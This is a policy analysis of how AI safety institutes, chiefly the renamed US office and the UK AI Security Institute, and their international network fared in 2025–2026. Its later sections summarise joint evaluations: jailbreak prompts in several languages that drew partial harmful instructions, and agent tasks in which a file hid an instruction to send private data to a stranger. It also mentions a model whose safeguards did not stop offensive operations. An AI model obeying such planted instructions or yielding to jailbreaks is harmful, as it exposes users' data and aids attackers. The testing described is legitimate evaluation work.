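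### When the sponsor leaves

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a working paper by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas covering 532 organisations up to 2014, found that one member's exit made no clear difference to an organisation's survival, but that the risk of death rose with the share of members leaving. The risk was about three times as high when a third of the members had left as when few or none had. The published version, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), drops the second finding. It reports that even the exit of a larger group is not strongly associated with death, perhaps because a smaller group of like-minded governments finds it easier to cooperate. The departure of a founding member does raise the risk.

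In the working paper, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas looked at exits by "regional hegemons", meaning the largest economy in each region, such as Brazil, Germany or the United States. They found 39 cases, counting each organisation once for every year in which a hegemon left it. Surprisingly, no organisation died in the year of such an exit, and only two died later. In their model, this corresponds to a fall of about 100% in the risk of dying.

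The absence of deaths among the 39 cases deserves little weight. In the same data, about 0.7% of organisations die in an average year, so 39 ordinary cases would produce about 0.3 deaths, and usually none. Powerful states may also be more likely to leave organisations that are sturdy enough to be worth fighting over. The 2024 article still reports the result for economically powerful members and supports it with case studies in which the exit led to reforms or drew the remaining members together. Losing a powerful member is rarely fatal, but whether it helps is much less certain.

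In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, and about half of those governments later rejoined. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and returned to it twice. By some calculations, governments never carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe withdrawal as usually a last attempt to bargain for better terms, often by a government whose aims have moved away from those of the other members.

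These findings have conflicting implications for the AI network, since the United States was both a founder and by far the most powerful member. The bargaining explanation also fits poorly because the network had no binding rules to renegotiate. An unhappy government therefore had little to gain from a dramatic exit and could send fewer people instead.

### National offices and informal meetings

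Of the AI institutions, only the OECD belongs to the population these scholars studied. The institutes are national government offices. The network, the summits and the G7 process are informal arrangements without a treaty or secretariat, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excluded ad hoc conferences.

Most theories predict that informal bodies will be weaker because they take fewer resources to set up, have fewer staff to defend them, and give governments less reason to build their own routines around them. Two findings are consistent with this. Earlier research that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites found that, between 1981 and 1992, bodies created by existing organisations, which took fewer resources for governments to join, ceased to exist at a significantly higher rate than those that states had founded directly. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of formal intergovernmental organisations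 among the 66 international bodies that the United States announced in January 2026 it would leave.

But an informal body is also hard to end. It has no treaty to cancel or building to sell, and a government that has lost interest saves almost nothing by announcing it. Of the formal organisations that have ended, 22% faded away, and the share is presumably much higher among informal ones. For forecasters, closure is therefore less of a concern than meetings becoming less frequent, shorter and attended by more junior officials.

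The relevant research for national offices is on American government agencies. Debre and Dijkstra quote its main political finding, from David Lewis in 2002: "When an agency's opponents gain power, the hazards of agency mortality increase." Young agencies, like young international organisations, are at particular risk. But Herbert Kaufman, who wrote the classic study of the subject in 1976, stressed that officials have strong motives to preserve the organisations they work for and are "active, energetic, persistent participants" in the politics that decide those organisations' fate.

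In January 2025 the US institute had most of the risk factors. It was fourteen months old, its opponents had just won the presidency, and it owed its existence to an executive order that Trump revoked on his first day. But it was part of NIST, an established agency that could keep the institute's staff under another name. The institutes in other countries faced no comparable change of government that month.

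### A forecast for January 2025

The percentages below are rough odds that a neutral forecaster could have drawn from this evidence. They are judgements, because no published rate fits most of these bodies. Hindsight can bias a forecast reconstructed afterwards, which is a reason to stay near the published rates and adjust them only for obvious differences. "Existing" means operating under any name or, for the summits, holding at least one more after Paris.

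| Institution | Chance of existing in December 2026 | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| US institute | 65% | hostile new government, weak legal basis |
| A typical institute elsewhere | 90% | youth |
| The network | 75% | founder and chair losing interest, no staff |
| The summit series | 80% | needs a new volunteer to host each time |
| Hiroshima process | 85% | depends on each year's G7 presidency |
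| OECD work on AI | 97% | American pressure on the programme |

On these odds, the forecaster would have expected about five of the six to last. If the risks were independent, the chance of all six lasting would be about three in ten. The true chance is somewhat higher because most of the risks came from Washington and would tend to occur together or not at all.

Because survival was so likely, it does little to distinguish Keohane's theory from its rivals. Suppose a follower of Keohane had given the network an 85% chance of surviving and a realist had given it 65%. An observer who began with equal confidence in the two theories would move only from 50% to 57% in Keohane's favour after learning that the network had survived. The closure of the US institute would also have been weak evidence, since Keohane's theory is about institutions that several governments share, and a single government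 can close its own office without consulting anyone.

The forecaster would have made bolder predictions about the condition of the survivors. The US institute had perhaps a one in five chance of keeping both its name and its original mandate, since the incoming administration disliked its purpose more than its technical work. The network would probably continue with fewer senior Americans and less joint testing. The G7 code would remain in place without serious revision, and each summit would follow the interests of its host government. The OECD was the most likely to keep producing roughly what it had before, because it had a large permanent staff, a broad mandate and principles that Trump's first administration had supported.

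## What became of the United States AI Safety Institute?

The US institute was still open in December 2026, under its third name. A forecaster in January 2025 would have given it about a 65% chance of lasting that long, the lowest of the six AI institutions. It had testing agreements with more AI companies than it had under Biden. But it had no permanent director, the White House was taking over its supervision, and it had played only a small part in the government's biggest decisions about AI models that year.

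### From safety to standards

In 2024 the institute's most valuable asset was its access to models. That August it announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. No law required either company to sign. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a model before its release. NIST's list of the office's publications still includes that test and the second draft of a set of guidelines from the same period.

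The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that its purpose was to reduce the risks of AI models. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that she also stressed watermarking AI-generated content so that people can recognize it. Her staff also talked to allied governments, partly to give companies similar conditions in different countries.

The institute's future was unclear for more than four months after Trump's return. It had no part in the Paris summit of February 2025 and narrowly escaped deep cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. Axios also reports that both Republicans and Democrats had considered the institute important, which may help explain why it escaped the cuts, although Axios names nobody who intervened.

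The name in that headline never came into use. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for it. The table compares them with what the institute had done or announced before Trump took office.

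| | AI Safety Institute, to January 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | reduce the risks of AI models | "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" and keep AI systems secure |
| Guidance | standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content | best practices for security, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Testing | voluntary agreements with developers | voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
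| Risks | national security, and wider concerns such as synthetic content | "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Foreign AI | no separate task announced | assess adversaries' models, backdoors, foreign influence and the state of international competition |
| Other agencies | lead a taskforce on testing for national security | develop methods and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
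| Other countries | chair the network and look for common approaches | resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensure American dominance of AI standards |

Axios had reported that an early draft of the announcement, seen by one of its sources, gave the office "largely the same responsibilities" as before, including its international work. That description fits the final text on guidance, testing and work with other agencies, but not on the rest. Two of the six tasks concern foreign AI, and the international task has nearly reversed. Staff who had looked for common approaches with other governments were now supposed to defend American companies against those governments' rules.

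The mandate's focus on "demonstrable" risks probably gave the office little reason to study a loss of human control over future AI systems. Evaluators can measure whether a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, but in 2025 few officials in the administration would have called loss of control a demonstrable risk.

Lutnick's explanation exaggerated the break with the past. He said that "censorship and regulations" had long been used under the guise of national security, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's guidance and tests were voluntary, so it had never limited anyone. The new mandate was a partial conversion that left the core of the technical work in place. The change was about as fast, and as close to the sponsor's new aims, as a realist would expect.

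### Testing under the new name

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. It had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also explains how the tests work. A developer gives the office a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what it is able to do rather than how reliably it refuses. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group the institute started in November 2024. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

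By then the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST does not divide that total between the two administrations, so we cannot tell from it whether testing sped up or slowed down after January 2025.

CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems at the point of purchase. It signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and NIST published reports on the statistics of AI evaluation and on monitoring AI systems after release. NIST's latest news items also describe a consortium for "AI innovation and adoption" with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. That stated purpose reflects Trump's policy, but much of the subject matter would have suited the old institute.

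The Action Plan's instruction to help write standards for responding to AI failures led to published guidance. Raunak, who works in another NIST laboratory, and Cihon, who works at CAISI, described the problem in *AI Incident Management* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop in May. By late November the office had published key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. This ordinary standards work, slow and cooperative, continued through a year in which the office lost two directors.

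It is harder to establish whether developers changed anything because of the tests. NIST says that the agreements help to drive voluntary improvements in products. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, looked at the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for the most important models of mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This comparison could understate CAISI's influence, because companies may have reasons to leave out what they learn from an American office that works with intelligence agencies.

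### The June order and the export controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to OODA Loop's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the order has three parts: better cyber defences for government systems, a voluntary framework for frontier model developers to deal with the government before release, and action against criminal misuse of AI. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a summary by the government technology vendor Carahsoft, adds that the order rules out any new mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

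Trump gave much of this work to other officials, even though the office had two years of experience testing models before release. In a letter to the White House, Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) pointed out that the order put the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The same officials were to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which handles electronic intelligence, would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

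The order's subject helps explain the choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as the latest in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity, and the NSA has far more people and secret knowledge in cyber operations than a small office at NIST. Still, the choice counts against the idea that CAISI was too hard to replace, because Trump was willing to build a second process elsewhere for one important kind of test.

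Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took a much blunter step. Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) described the events in a letter that August. The department invoked a rarely used export-control power and told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone worldwide.

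The company and the department then negotiated in private for eighteen days. A set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls completely on 30 June. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6, its newest model, after talks with the administration.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which gave the order, and had apparently tested the Anthropic model only days earlier. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities and held technical meetings with the company. But Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little effect, and that the outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department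 to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Such accounts rely on anonymous officials with their own reasons to talk, but the senators' letter offers some support for this one. Seven weeks after the shutdown, the senators were still asking which agencies evaluated models and made these decisions, and what CAISI's role was.

After these events, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The framework is formally voluntary, but developers have good reason to take part because they all watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market overnight, without published criteria or an obvious way to appeal. The administration's deadline for putting the framework into effect was in late July, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026), but the text was still secret in mid-October. Conner lists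 several questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to the UK institute, which depends on American companies for the models it tests. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the advocacy group Protect Democracy went to court for information about the framework.

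Legal commentators had disagreed about the order before Commerce acted against Anthropic. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought that it contained the basic structure of a workable system but mistakenly left participation voluntary. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and tried to avoid ordinary rulemaking and judicial review. The events of the following weeks favour Heath, since the government had ample power to stop a release but lacked rules for using it. Some in the industry apparently agreed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found people in technology companies who wished for a return to Biden-style regulation.

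By the summer of 2026, the United States had stronger controls over AI releases than in 2024, when the institute could test models only with developers' consent, but the institute's successor was not in charge of these controls.

### What the public can still read

Budd wrote his letter because the Wall Street Journal had reported on 9 June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its model test results. In November the Associated Press reported that the office "has stopped publishing its research", in a story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

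That is too strong. NIST's list includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, a week after the reported ban, and an item on GLM-5.3, which the same company released in August. It also includes a July assessment, conducted jointly with the UK institute, of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) in late November, requesting comments on draft guidance by 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for example in trying to make a weapon, and "SI" is the administration's new abbreviation for AI.

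Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The Action Plan had told the office to study both and to publish its findings where appropriate. CAISI has also published little about American models. NIST's list includes a 2025 item on the office's collaboration with American developers, but every model the list names since the first renaming is Chinese. In 2024 the institute had published a joint test of an American model.

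Secrecy can reasonably be defended in some of these cases. A detailed report on how to get dangerous help from a widely used model would be useful to attackers, and developers might offer less access if they expected bad publicity. Neither reason explains why the office would withhold findings on Chinese censorship. Budd argued for openness, saying that published results help other researchers and that CAISI had used its reports to warn American companies away from unsafe Chinese models. His argument is mostly about competition with China, and the office's work on that subject had the most support in Trump's own party and has survived best.

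### Three directors and a second new name

The White House removed Collin Burns as director of CAISI in April 2026, four days after he started. Burns was a respected AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a department official, everyone had understood the appointment to be interim from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

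In May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. It announced no change to the agreements.

Meanwhile, control was moving to the White House. In about April, Lutnick invited two presidential advisers, Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage the office jointly with his department. In October, the administration planned to have three of the office's senior officials report to them. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, quotes a White House official attributing the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally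 to one of its offices.

Critics fear that political officials will alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others told the Associated Press that the office might gain prominence, and perhaps money, by moving closer to Trump. The Anthropic episode gives some support to the second view, because the people with influence in June were those the president listened to. But foreign governments and rival companies will find a test result useful only if they believe that nobody has edited it, and an office run from the White House will find it harder to convince them.

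The second renaming had a separate cause. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order, signed by Trump on 29 September 2026, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". By the next day NIST had retitled its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, as *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

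NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement of June 2025, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that it refers to "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The first renaming came with a new mandate, but this one left the office's job the same, so name changes are a poor guide to when the office itself changed.

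Trump added new layers above the office that autumn. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. He also created a "Super Intelligence Force" after a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News (*Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

### A working office or a shell?

One reading of this history is that the office survived opposition and was still there when the government wanted testing again. Another is that the administration took it over and kept it in name only.

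The evidence on staff mostly points to continuity. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, was still the office's head of AI safety in July 2026. Two people familiar with the office told Transformer that it was continuing the testing and research it had done since the Biden administration. Transformer describes its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. The Associated Press mentions departures but doesn't say how many. Enough of the staff probably stayed for CAISI to count as the same organisation as the institute of 2024.

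The Associated Press puts the office's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article for grant applicants and a weaker source, reports that the budget was the same in 2024 and 2025. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, because the office also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. It reports that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The two budget ratios are consistent, since eight times $10 million and six times $15 million both imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

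Apart from the loan, the office's funding remains at its 2024 level, but its workload has grown. It now works with five major developers instead of two, has two extra tasks on foreign AI, and tests far more capable models. This is closer to drift than to a rescue or a takeover, since the office has fallen behind its job without any cuts.

The methods carried over too. Agreements with developers, tests before release, joint work with the British, and the interagency taskforce all date from 2024 and were still in use in 2026. This continuity is the best evidence for the first reading. When officials became worried about Anthropic's models, CAISI already had staff who could test one and a contract that allowed it. A government starting from nothing would first have had to persuade companies to hand over unreleased models during a dispute with one of them.

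The first reading also requires that the government used the capability it had, and its record there is poor. Officials briefed the director and then decided on other grounds. Trump gave the classified cyber tests to other agencies. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate programme that NIST itself opened in July to grade AI models on data kept for that purpose. There are signs that the office may yet matter more. Reuters reports that it has a role in the framework for testing models before release, and Transformer had heard in July that this role would be "crucial", but the framework is secret, so nobody outside the government can check these reports.

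The office completed dozens of evaluations and signed up three of the world's largest AI developers, so it is not a shell, but it has little independence left. Of the six measures of persistence, it does well on existence and on membership, if membership means the companies that work with it. Its resources are flat, its mandate is partly converted, and its output is substantial but harder to see. It does worst on influence, though the decline may be smaller than it looks, because the institute had little influence in January 2025 and had never faced a decision like the one about Anthropic.

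The office also gained defenders, though later than historical institutionalists might have predicted. There is little public evidence that anyone defended it in 2025. In 2026 Budd asked the White House to let it publish, Khanna and the five senators demanded answers about its role and leadership, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give it more money and support. Members of the House Science Committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the office's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. A more ambitious draft bill would authorise $100 million, move the office out of NIST and give it the power to license independent auditors of AI models.

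The office's duties still had no basis in statute when the committee took up the first bill in June. Since Trump revoked Biden's order, the office has depended on the commerce secretary's instructions and a White House plan. The next secretary could rewrite its mandate as quickly as Lutnick did.

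## What became of the other institutes and their network?

Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name more than three months before the United States did. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes the institute's new focus as serious AI risks "with security implications". These include using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

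### What left the British remit

Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he said in a written statement that the institute's new name reflected the priorities its staff "have always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that former prime minister Rishi Sunak had also asked the institute to study social harms. It had looked at whether AI could manipulate public opinion and whether biased systems could do damage in transport or the emergency services, and had invited grant applications on both subjects. Both were later dropped from its remit. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through other programmes. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, doubted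 that there was still a plan to address these harms.

Meyer also thought that the institute had stopped working on the risk of humans losing control of AI, but the later evidence is against him. Kyle wrote in his letter to the committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain could not ignore them. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced grants to 60 projects on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, from a fund that had reached £27 million. Britain therefore stopped working on social harms but kept working on the most speculative risk, whereas Lutnick told the American office to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks.

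### Washington's part in the change

The timing suggests American influence. Vance gave his Paris speech on 11 February, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, and Kyle renamed the institute three days after the speech. Kyle told Axios (2025) that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress", which is similar to the language of Vance's speech. Meyer read the change as part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump.

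Better evidence comes from a short bill that ministers shelved at about the same time, which would have required companies to give large AI models to the institute for testing. According to the Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025), which relied on three Labour sources, Trump's election led ministers to reconsider because they did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Kyle had suggested in December that the bill was well advanced, but in February the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told MPs that there was no bill. Anonymous sources can be wrong about motives, but the public statements fit their account.

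The change also had domestic reasons. Earlier that month, the government had announced that it would ban AI tools built to make images of child sexual abuse, and the new team's work supported that law. Arranging a joint team with the Home Office takes longer than three days, so Vance's speech can't have been the cause, though Trump's election could have been. Kyle told the committee that the change met "public expectations", but cited no evidence of what the public expected.

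The wish to please Washington probably explains the date, the delay to the bill and the promise to stay out of arguments about free speech. By Kyle's own account the institute's work had never centred on free speech, so few people in Britain needed that promise, while the Trump administration had been complaining about censorship for weeks. Domestic priorities explain the rest better. A government that only wanted to please Washington would have had no reason to keep paying for research into loss of control, the type of worry that Vance had just dismissed as hand-wringing.

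### Growth under the new name

The UK institute has grown into the strongest of the group. Its yearly budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that sum covers three years, it would raise the yearly budget by around 60%. The same package included £100 million for a new laboratory on AI and biological threats. Ministers added the money out of concern over security incidents earlier in the year involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, rather than to keep open an old office that would be hard to replace.

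*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May carried by The Star, describes four experts at the British institute trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to their own algorithm. The report also calls the institute a model for other countries. The institute has also published a report on trends in frontier AI and a playbook for engineers who run evaluations. Developers at least acknowledge some of its findings, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their 2026 safety documents.

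The UK's AI Security Institute has also moved closer to the prime minister. In September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, and his office published the letter the next day. The institute's weak point is still access to American companies' models. The shelved bill would have given it a legal right to that access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

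### The institutes that kept "safety"

Most other governments did not follow Britain and the United States in dropping the word "safety". The institutes of Singapore, South Korea and Canada still used it in mid-2026, and the European Union's AI Office has a Safety Unit. The word *sécurité* in the name of the French body, INESIA, can mean either safety or security.

Joint work shows what these bodies do more directly than their budgets would. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the network's three joint tests and estimates how many people from each country were credited in the two 2025 tests.

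| Member | Test of February 2025 | Test of July 2025 | People credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | led, ran all the main language tests | led the part on fraud and data leaks | 12, then 12 |
| Japan | co-led, ran its own tests | checked results, analysed Japanese | 5, then 3 |
| South Korea | analysed Korean | ran its own variations | 7, then 7 |
| Canada | analysed Cantonese and Farsi | analysed Farsi and cyber results | 4, then 9 |
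| France | supplied a cyber test, analysed French | wrote tasks, ran its own variations | 3, then 6 |
| EU AI Office | commented | ran cyber tests | 0, then 4 |

Only Japan's role clearly shrank, and that may just reflect how the members divided the second job. France, South Korea and the EU moved from commenting on other people's results to running models themselves. Canada more than doubled its team but has no recorded model runs in any of the tests. Adan and colleagues point out that Kenya, a much poorer country, has none either.

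The South Korean and Singaporean institutes have since run a joint test without the rest of the network, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They gave AI agents 12 routine office tasks, such as helping a new employee get started, and checked whether the agents leaked passwords or sent information to the wrong people.

When Australia took part in the July 2025 test, it drew on researchers at its national science agency, a university and several private groups, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). A year later it contributed to the network through a new Australian AI Safety Institute, as the department's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) records. Australia chose that name after both Britain and the United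 States had dropped it. This suggests that at least some governments other than the American one would still create such an institute today, so we don't need to explain why they keep one by how hard it would be to replace.

### A network without its chair

The ten members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), they promised to work together on researching the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, building common practices for testing it, developing shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and including countries "at all levels of development".

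NIST also announced more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images and sound. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years. The American contribution was $3.8 million through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

In the first joint test, the 2024 pilot on Llama 3.1, evaluators measured the model's academic knowledge, how often it made claims that a supplied text did not support, and its performance in different languages. According to Adan and colleagues, the American institute ran a test in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The evaluators also learned that small differences in method could change the results, which is a reason to have a network.

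Singapore led the second test in February 2025, with Japan as co-leader, and Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language part. The institutes put about 700 prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A third model judged every answer, and people who knew the language then checked its judgements.

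Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. The judging model was a poor substitute for human judges in some languages, and disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. Most results come from a single run, so the smaller gaps between languages may be due to chance.

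The third test, in July 2025, was harder because it dealt with agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group was harmless but careless, such as a request to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. Britain again ran a separate part on cybersecurity.

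One model passed an average of 46% of the tasks and the other 23%, both well below the figures in the second test. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots. They may be right, but the pass rate is a bad measure of this because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out. The judging models disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the model and language, and generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

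The United States had almost stopped taking part in this work by then. For the second test, Adan and colleagues found only a mention of American comments on the cybersecurity results, and they rate the evidence for even that as weak. The Americans took no part in the third test. Yet the number of people credited rose from 46 in the second test to 70 in the third, none of them from the US institute.

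Keohane mainly argues that cooperation can continue after the leading power declines or withdraws. He also warns that shared research depends on its strongest members, but the joint tests did continue for a time. This was possible partly because the members were comparing methods, and the second test used open-weight models, which anybody can download, so they did not need unreleased American models. But Adan and colleagues found no further joint test by October 2026. By then South Korea had paired with Singapore, and Britain with the United States. The British and American institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together that July. The full network may have lost interest in joint testing, or its members may have found that two institutes can do the work more easily than ten.

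The smaller members also had limited control over the tests. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the third test, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own method. Adan and colleagues note that automated scoring was least reliable in languages whose speakers had the least say over the scoring, though they accept that they cannot show that one caused the other.

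### San Diego and Seoul

The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in early December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members the network had in 2024.

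The British and American accounts of this meeting are very different. The British one announces the coordinator role but doesn't mention that CAISI hosted the meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) names CAISI as the host but leaves out the coordinator. It also credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before any office had that name. NIST says that the Americans take part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. The White House's Action Plan had told officials to use their seats in international bodies for exactly these purposes.

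The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Most are sound and modest. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are.

The next meeting outside a summit was in Seoul in the summer of 2026, again beside a research conference. It coincided with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The document is for outside evaluators who test models for companies and governments, and much of it is practical. For example, it advises evaluators who adjust prompts to get the best out of a model to do so on one set of questions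 and report results from another, because otherwise the score will be too high. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest unseen until the end.

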